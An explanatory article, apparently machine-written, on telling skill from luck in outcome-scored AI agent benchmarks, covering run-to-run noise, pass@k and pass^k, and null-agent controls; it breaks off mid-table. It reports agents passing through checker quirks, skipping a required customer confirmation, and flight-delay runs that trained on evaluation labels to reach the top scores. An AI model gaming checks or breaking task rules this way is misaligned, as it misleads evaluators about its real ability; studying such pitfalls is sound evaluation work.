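# Telling skill from luck when AI agents are scored only on outcomes

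## What a pass in an end-state benchmark can and cannot mean

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in an environment over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or writing to a customer. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. An attempt is called a run (or trajectory) and is recorded as the sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Many benchmarks score a run with an end-state check, a rule that covers only the final result. These checks are objective and easy to run, but they don't show why a run passed. A competent agent, a lucky one and one that exploited a fault in the test can all produce the same final result.

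### Two end-state checks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 coding tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The agent receives the text of one report and the complete codebase, and must produce a patch, a file of changes to the code. A scoring program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of those tests failed before the original programmers' repair and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that old functions still work. The patch must pass every test. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid patch at all therefore count equally as failures.

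*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. A second language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. Given the shop's rules and her preferences, the only correct result is to return the bottle and refund her credit card. The run passes if the final database matches that result and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Nothing else about the conversation affects the score. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a final-state score leaves out efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

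The same agent may get a different result when it repeats either task. A language model computes probabilities for possible continuations, and a random number generator picks one. A seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, though people also loosely say "five seeds" to mean five repeats that differ only by chance. In τ-bench the database responds deterministically, so the variation comes from the sampled messages of the agent and the simulated customer. SWE-bench runs its tests in a fixed software environment, so most of the variation comes from the agent's own sampling. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents, also lists randomness in how a provider's machines serve the model, so two runs with the same seed can still differ.

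### Three meanings of a lucky success

In the simplest sense, a pass is lucky if the agent would usually fail that task. Such a pass is a chance success, meaning that the agent's success probability on the task is low. Success probability is how often a given agent would pass a given task over repeated attempts under stated conditions.

People also call a pass lucky when it results from an environment quirk, a feature of the environment or its checker that lets an agent pass without the ability that the task should test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in the airline half of τ-bench. Some of its tasks ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database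 unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the leading models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database match as capturing whether the agent understood the task, but on these tasks an agent can match the database without understanding the request.

The empty agent will pass the same tasks on every attempt, so its success probability on them is 1 or close to it. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, because an agent can solve the task without the target ability. They separate it from outcome validity, which fails when the checker accepts a wrong result, as can happen in SWE-bench when a wrong patch passes the tests. They cite earlier work in which agents could pass without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a manually vetted version.

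The remaining sense concerns how the agent worked. An unsound success is a pass reached by steps that were careless, unjustified or against the rules, whatever the success probability. Yao and colleagues concede that their check can let one through: the agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and the database would match all the same. An agent with that habit could pass Mei Davis's task a hundred times out of a hundred. (AgentLens, a method for scoring the steps of a run, uses the label "Lucky Pass" for passing runs with poor step scores; despite the name, the label does not imply a low success probability.)

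Conversely, a pass can be a chance success even when every step of the run was sound. Suppose that in nine of ten runs, an agent overlooks the fare rules and gets a flight change wrong. In the tenth, it happens to open the policy, checks the ticket class, asks the customer to confirm and makes the right change.

Success probability describes how often an agent passes a task over many attempts, a quirk is a feature of the environment, and soundness describes the steps of a single run. Repeating a task a hundred times will expose a low success probability but won't change the empty agent's score. A missing confirmation will show up in one transcript, but that transcript gives little idea of how often the agent would pass. A return without confirmation passes only because the checker ignores confirmations, so it could also count as a quirk. It is still useful to separate this case from the empty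 agent's, because the agent that skipped confirmation found the right order, item and refund method, while the empty agent found nothing.

### Skill as success probability, and why the conditions matter

Here an agent's skill means its success probability averaged over a stated set of tasks, under stated conditions. Luck, in the plainest sense, means passing when failure was more likely. For a single task x, Zhang defines the success probability μ(x) as the expected value of Y over runs with the agent's configuration held fixed, where Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A single run gives an unbiased but, in Zhang's words, "very imprecise" estimate of μ(x). If μ(x) is 0.5, for example, the estimate will be either 0 or 1, off by 0.5 in both cases. Repeated runs make the estimate more precise and allow other summaries, such as the chance of at least one pass in k attempts (pass@k) or of k passes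 in a row (pass^k).

Evaluators need to state the set of tasks they mean because a benchmark score can be used to describe performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on a wider population of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the list is only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

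Conditions move the number too, sometimes by more than the gap between competing models:

- **The software around the model.** A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, analysed public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 spanned 15 percentage points across four different scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Gemini 3 Pro spanned only 4 points across four.
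- **Computing resources.** Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, varied the resources available to agents in coding tests. Between three times the specified allocation and no cap, success rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Some approaches, such as pulling in large software dependencies, work only with generous allocations. Terminal-Bench version 4.0 responded to this kind of problem by calibrating time, processor and memory limits.
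- **The simulated customer.** Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points with the choice of language model playing the customer.

A high score can therefore reflect real skill under one set of conditions and still not carry over to others. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument about τ-bench's airline tasks. The study examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer has instructions to push the agent into breaking policy. An agent that scores well on the whole benchmark could do badly where customers push like this more often.

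What counts as chance also depends on which conditions are held fixed. If the seed, the servers, the customer's replies and everything else are fixed, each attempt has only one possible result, so its success probability is 0 or 1 and luck plays no part. If the customer's replies can vary, the result depends partly on luck again. A success probability is therefore defined only when the agent, the task and what may change between attempts are all specified.

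### How one outcome splits into skill and luck

Once the conditions are fixed, an exact identity connects the result of a single run to the success probability behind it. Let V be the chance, at a given moment in the run, that the agent will go on to pass. At the start, V is the success probability. When the agent samples an action, V rises if that action is better than the agent's average choice at that point, and falls if it is worse. When the environment responds, V moves again, according to whether the response is kinder or harsher than the average response to that action. At the end V is 1 or 0. Adding up the moves makes all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves:

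outcome = success probability at the start + sum of changes from the actions the agent happened to sample + sum of changes from environment chance

Both sums average zero over repeated runs because V before an action is already the average over the actions the agent might sample, weighted by how often it samples them. The same holds for the environment's responses.

Suppose an agent picks plan A or plan B with equal chance. Plan A succeeds 80% of the time and plan B 20%, so the agent's probability of success, V, is 0.5 before it picks. Choosing A raises V by 0.3, and choosing B lowers it by 0.3. After that, chance determines whether the run ends in a pass (V = 1) or a failure (V = 0).

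| Run | Share of all runs | Start | Change from the plan | Change from chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes | 40% | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| A, fails | 10% | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B, passes | 10% | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
| B, fails | 40% | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The two passing runs get the same score, even though the agent chose well and needed a little luck in one, and chose badly and needed a lot in the other. One in five passing runs used plan B. The contributions of plan and chance each average zero over all four rows, but not over the passes alone. Among passing runs, the plan contributes +0.18 on average and chance +0.32, so selecting only successes also selects for good luck.

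Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive the general form of this identity for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second agent called nature, and call the agent's part "skill" and nature's part "luck". When an agent is compared with its own usual behaviour, the skill part also averages zero, so the starting term, not the skill part, shows how good the agent is. The name "skill" fits better when the comparison is with a different agent. Compared with the coin-flipping agent above, an agent that always picks A gets +0.3 from its choices every time. Adding this to the starting term of 0.5 gives its own success probability of 0.8.

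Using the identity requires values of V, which nobody knows for most agent tasks. In poker, the odds of the cards are known, so an evaluator can subtract part of the luck directly (a chance correction). For a coding agent, an evaluator has to estimate V.

Even with perfect estimates, the identity measures only skill at whatever the check rewards, because V is the chance of passing the check. For the empty agent on a non-refundable ticket, V starts at 1 and never changes, so the result is flawless skill and no luck. Skipping the customer's confirmation also doesn't lower V if the database still matches. A choice that lowers V isn't necessarily unreasonable, because the calculation uses the true odds and the agent may have had good grounds for thinking plan B was better.

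### Outcome bias in human judgement

Once people have seen how a decision turned out, they are bad at judging whether it was reasonable given what the chooser knew. They tend to judge it by its result, a habit called outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for this bias by giving participants the relevant odds along with the result.

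In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Participants rated this decision twice, separately, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Many participants remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect.

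Baron and Hershey also tested monetary gambles, because participants may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. They told participants that a fair roulette wheel settled the results and that the chooser had no further relevant information. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. In the first experiment, the researchers asked eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants in a pre-registered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found the same bias.

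*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that write lessons from their own runs. These agents may mistake luck for skill and turn a chance result into a lasting rule.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results is sensible when the judge knows much less than the decision maker did, or when the results help reveal unknown odds. Readers of benchmark scores are often in that position. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new agent is equally likely to be one that passes a task 90% of the time or one that passes it 30% of the time. A single pass moves the odds from even to three to one in favour of the better agent. But if the evaluator already knows that plan B works one time in five, the same pass should not affect their judgment of whether choosing it was wise.

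## Running the same task many times

The most direct way to check whether an agent passed a task by luck is to give it the same task again. But Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that research papers, model releases and public leaderboards usually report pass@1, the share of tasks passed, from a single run per task. They measure how much that score varies from run to run.

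### 60,000 runs of six coding agents

The study ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model with 123 billion parameters. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote themselves, so none of the models can have been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train that model.

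Each of the six pairings attempted every task ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely continuation. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely one.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks passed across the ten repeats, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical repeat falls from the average.

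| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

For each row and temperature, the best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 scored from 60.6% to 66.6%, and a researcher who ran it once could have published either figure. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from runs like these.

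Some differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2's pass rate was nearly 29 points higher on nano-agent than on R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent when its temperature was lowered to 0, so an evaluator who uses that setting to remove luck may be measuring a weaker agent.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove chance

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't get rid of the luck either. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings and didn't fall in any.

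The remaining randomness comes from how computers do arithmetic. A computer rounds the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware, on how the software divides the work among processors, and on how many other requests the server is handling in the same batch. When two continuations are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

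Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and found that the two usually diverge within the first 1% of the run. Lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 delayed the first difference by only a sentence or two. Its median position moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

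In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to change a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. Their outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first agent looked only in the file where it assumed the class would be, inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and passed. The wording at token 94 may not fully explain the difference in outcome, because many more random choices came after it. Testing this would require restarting the run from that token many times with each wording.

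### What pass@k and pass^k measure

With repeated runs, an evaluator can estimate pass@k (at least one pass in k attempts) and pass^k (all k). Suppose the agent made m runs of a task and passed c of them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The formulas count the possible groups of k runs among the m recorded runs. pass^k is the share of groups that contain only passes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one pass. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

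Suppose an agent passed a task in 5 of 10 runs, and k = 4. There are 210 ways to choose four runs from ten. Five of those groups contain only passes, so pass^4 is 5/210, or 2.4%. Another five contain only failures, and the remaining 205 include at least one pass, so pass@4 is 205/210, or 97.6%.

If the agent's true success probability is 0.5, pass^4 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, but the evaluator only knows that the agent passed five out of ten runs. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. For an agent with a true probability of 0.5, estimates from ten runs average 10.2% with this method and exactly 6.25% with the counting formula, although the formula can be far off on any single task.

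The estimator works well only as an average over many tasks, so it is a mistake to read the estimate for one task as a forecast. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulations, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from 8 passes in 10 trials and concludes that eight users in a row would have only a 2.2% chance of all having a good experience. If the agent's success probability is 80%, the chance is 17%. One more pass in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20%.

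Pass^4 and pass@4 can distinguish between agents that have the same pass@1. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass^4 and pass@4 are also 50%, while the second's are 6% and 94%. None of the first agent's passes is due to luck, while each of the second's could as easily have been a failure.

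Real agents fall between these extremes, and two with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they solve the same tasks. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of tasks in programming the rules of video games, agents built on GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both had a pass@1 of 34.7%, but the GLM-5.2 agent solved 22.2% of the tasks in all three attempts, while the Kimi-K3 agent solved only 15.3%. An agent built on OpenAI's Astra model was highly consistent when *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested it five times on 50 tasks in operating a computer. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two tasks, and never on the other six.

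Dividing pass^k by pass@1 measures the luck in a single-run score. For a pass picked at random from the agent's record, the ratio estimates the chance that the agent would also pass the same task in all k − 1 further attempts. The last column of this table gives the ratio for published figures.

| Agent | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k | Chance that a pass holds up in k − 1 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
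| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 45% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 77% |
| Astra on *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 on *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 34.7% | 48.6% | 22.2% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 on *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 34.7% | 51.4% | 15.3% | 44% |

When DeepSWE-preview passes a task, it would pass all of four more attempts only 45% of the time. An agent with the same 34.4% chance of passing each task would do so 1.4% of the time. Most of the difference between DeepSWE-preview's passes and failures comes from differences between the tasks, and much of the rest comes from chance.

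*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses another measure of consistency. For each task it takes the share of passes p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task it always passes or always fails, and 0 on a task it passes exactly half the time. With the study's five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of passing would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly. The researchers tested 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and found low consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

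Repetition can also rule out bad luck as the reason for a failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage data analysis tasks, found one group of tasks where pass^3 equalled pass@3 for GPT-6 Astra. The agent solved each of those tasks either all three times or never, so any one run would have given the same results as all three.

### How noisy a benchmark score is

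A benchmark score is an average of passes and fails, so its noise follows from the success probabilities of the individual tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability μ, the variance of that one result is μ(1 − μ). When the tasks are independent of each other, variances add up. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out the general version of the result. For N tasks:

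run-to-run standard deviation = √(sum of μ(1 − μ) over the tasks) / N

For the specialist, every μ is 0 or 1, so every term is zero and the score never changes. For the coin-flipper on 500 tasks, the terms add up to 500 × 0.25 = 125, so the standard deviation is √125 ≈ 11.2 tasks, or 2.2 percentage points.

Many people use the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/N) as a shortcut, since it needs only the overall score p. It assumes that every task has the same success probability, so it gives 2.2 points for both agents and is an upper limit on this kind of noise. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym it gives 2.1 points, while Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so chance had a visible effect on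 only 35. The standard deviation for a session of four runs per task was 1.0 point, while the binomial formula gives 1.75.

Two runs per task are enough for a first estimate of the noise, because the average of μ(1 − μ) equals pass@1 minus pass^2.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study of 60,000 runs. If an evaluator runs each once, their scores will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

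To detect a true difference Δ between two agents with standard deviation σ, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of runs of each:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With noise of σ = 1.5 points and a difference of Δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs of the whole benchmark, for a total of 9,000 attempts. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many runs, or 36 per agent. For a 2-point difference, each agent needs 2 runs at the lowest noise level in the study (0.7 points) and 13 at the highest (1.8 points). Two coin-flippers would need 20 runs each, and two specialists would need only one each.

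A team that cares about only one task has a harder time, because it can't average over other tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested the result on a million flights the agents never saw, and the score was the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 runs. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A reliable ranking would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

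Reinforcement learning researchers had the same argument earlier about random seeds, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka briefly recount. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2018 that randomness in the methods and their environments made reported improvements hard to interpret. By 2021 the field had moved to computationally demanding benchmarks with only a few runs per task, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that comparisons based on so few runs were unreliable. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and using averages that a few extreme runs cannot distort.

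Current agent benchmarks differ in how many times they run each task. The public leaderboard data for SWE-bench Verified that Wang analysed contain one answer per task. Three attempts have become common elsewhere, though often only for some of the models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building and changing web applications, ran closed models three times and open ones once. The repeats still showed that the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, was much smaller than the variation of about 0.025 between runs of each model.

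Researchers don't repeat every run mostly because of money. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) puts the cost of running every setting in its study three times at about $7,500. The researchers repeated all eight baseline settings but only nine of the 24 settings that tested their new methods.

### More runs do not replace more tasks

The specialist's score never changes between runs, but its generalized accuracy, in NIST's sense, is still uncertain. On 500 other tasks from the same source, it might solve 240 or 265. Wang calls this variation between task sets data noise and the variation between repeats prediction noise, and the two variances add up to the total variance. The total noise is 2.2 points for both agents, but it is all data noise for the specialist and all prediction noise for the coin-flipper, so repeating the tasks helps only with the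 coin-flipper.

Evaluators comparing two agents can cancel much of the data noise by comparing their results task by task, since agents of similar strength tend to do badly on the same tasks. Most of the remaining noise is prediction noise, which repeated runs can reduce. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50%, their scores must differ by 12 points for a simple comparison of single runs to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

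*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a workshop paper by Buran and Čadek at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes another way repeats can mislead. It starts with the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of passing depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Under that model, an agent has the same chance of passing each of two equally difficult tasks, so repeats on them behave like flips of the same coin. Real results are often more extreme. An agent may pass one of the tasks every time and never pass the other, for reasons a single difficulty number cannot capture. Statisticians call this excess spread overdispersion.

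To allow for it, Buran and Čadek add one parameter, κ. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, use the same device and write it out. For agent i and task j, with n repeats:

log-odds of p = α + ability of i − difficulty of j

number of passes ~ BetaBinomial(n, κp, κ(1 − p))

Here α sets the chance for an average agent on an average task. The second line means that each agent and task pair first draws its own success probability from a distribution centred on p, and then keeps it for all n repeats. A large κ holds the draws close to p. A small one lets them spread towards 0 and 1, so repeats on the same task agree more than coin flips would. (Simecek and colleagues describe a small κ the other way round, as less agreement, but their equations and their results both point to more.)

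With p = 0.5 and κ = 2, every count from 0 to 10 passes in ten repeats is equally likely. The agent passes all ten or fails all ten on 18% of such tasks, compared with 0.2% if each attempt were a fair coin flip. Ten repeats on one task give only as much information about the agent's general ability as 2.5 single attempts at different tasks of the same difficulty. An evaluator who counts them as ten independent results will report error bars that are too narrow.

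Buran and Čadek found strong overdispersion both on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Accounting for it hardly changed the ranking of the agents but showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty. Overdispersion is compatible with the small coding agent's score being steadier than the binomial formula predicts, because both results follow from success probabilities close to 0 or 1. An agent with such probabilities scores much the same whenever it repeats the same tasks, so the repeats provide little evidence about its performance on other tasks.

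Small benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 with its 89 tasks, make these problems worse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual error bars, which rely on averages over large samples, are inadequate for smaller, specialised benchmarks and shouldn't be used with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Noise from the environment

The formula for run-to-run noise assumes that task results are independent. A slow server or a shortage of memory can break that assumption by affecting many tasks at once. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports that one unchanged agent's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points on τ³, 7.8 on OSWorld, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench across four or five separate evaluations. If tasks are independent and scored from 0 to 100, their average can have a standard deviation of 20 points only when there are about six tasks or fewer.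 Estimates from five evaluations are rough, but the PinchBench spread suggests either very few tasks or conditions that changed between evaluations.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* isolates one such condition, the resource limit. The company ran the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits. In the strictest setup, the system shut down the agent's environment if it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory even briefly. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks in that setup, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap.

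The success rate didn't follow the error rate closely. Up to three times the recommended resources, it didn't change by more than noise, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level it rose, and with no cap it was 6 points higher than under the strict limit. In one task, fitting a statistical model, agents that start by installing a large set of Python libraries run out of memory under tight limits before writing any of their solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

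The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also says, without measurements, that time limits matter in some setups and that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy.

Repeating a task over several days can average out bad luck such as a brief memory spike or a busy server. The resource cap stays the same in every run, so repetition doesn't remove its effect. A hundred runs under a tight cap will give a very precise score for that cap, but they won't show that the agent would score 6 points higher in another setup. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points until they know that the setups match.

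### Whether pass^k is too strict

An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of passing a given task eight times in a row (pass^8). Even with a 99% success rate on every task, pass^100 is only 37%. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, and few uses of an agent require it never to fail.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the more an agent does on its own, the more consistent it needs to be. An inconsistent coding assistant is merely annoying if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but when a customer-service agent issues refunds unattended, each failure reaches a customer. The paper adds that variety between runs is an advantage for brainstorming.

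The lenient measure suits searches for security flaws, because a security team loses little if the first scan misses a flaw and the third one catches it. Simecek and colleagues had ten inexpensive models look for 95 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, with four identical passes each. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one pass. Of the vulnerabilities that a model found, 62% turned up in only some of its four passes, and pass^4 would count all of these as failures. The team does have to review three or four reported findings for each known vulnerability that the scanner rediscovers. One pass from each of the four best models covered 68 vulnerabilities on average, slightly more than the 65 covered by four passes of the strongest model.

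Retries are useful only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage and someone can recognise a successful one. Without a way to recognise success, a high pass@k may reflect only luck. An agent that guesses correctly 5% of the time will have a pass@50 of 92%, but its user won't know which of the 50 answers are right. Pass^k is too strict a forecast of an agent's usefulness when retries take little time or money and are easy to check. It is still better evidence about luck than pass@k, because lucky guesses raise pass@k quickly and pass^k hardly at all.

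### Successes that repetition cannot expose

Picking the best of several attempts can also mean picking one that broke the rules. In the flight-delay task, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, either by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation or by computing statistics from the batch of flights being scored. Those ten included the seven highest scores in the study, and without them the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Keeping only the top result would have selected a rule-breaking run, and more attempts would have made that more likely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected the rule-breaking runs before taking the best of three. This reliably improved on a single attempt, by 0.0081 at the median, even though three runs were far too few to rank the agents.

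Repeating a task can't expose a quirk that works every time. The empty agent's pass^k on τ-bench's airline tasks would stay at about 38% for any k. Exposing such a quirk requires a control, an agent that ought to fail. Repetition can also miss faulty tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 left after excluding those in which other researchers had found errors. Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks, but consistency was not reliably better. A wrong answer key can make an agent fail as consistently as a lack of skill can.

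A high pass^k also doesn't distinguish the agent that skips the customer's confirmation from one that always asks for it. The paper notes that its own measures have the same limit, since an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

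## Do-nothing agents, random agents and altered environments

Evaluators use two kinds of control to look for environment quirks. One is a null agent, which does nothing or acts without observing the environment, and so should fail. If it passes a task, the task doesn't test the intended skill. The other control changes a detail of the environment that shouldn't matter. An agent with the intended skill should score about the same after the change, but one that relied on the detail should score worse. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games used both controls several years before there were benchmarks for language-model agents.

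### Playing Atari from memory

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets a program play Atari 2600 games. Almost all of these games are deterministic. They start in the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. A program can therefore earn a high score by finding one good sequence and replaying it.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the points each one earned. In each new game it follows the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to search for a better one. The tree also stores what appeared on the screen, but in a deterministic game that depends only on the actions, so the Brute never has to interpret the images. Under an earlier scoring protocol, it beat the best learning method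 of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The researchers introduced sticky actions to expose this kind of memorising. At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A player who watches the screen can correct for the delay a moment later, but one replaying a memorised sequence can't. If the sequence switches action ten times, the chance that all ten switches happen on schedule is 0.75^10, or 5.6%.

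The researchers compared the Brute with two programs that learn to react to the screen. DQN is a neural network, and Sarsa is a simpler method that works from hand-designed features of the image. Each program played 50 million frames with sticky actions and 50 million without. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky |
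|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
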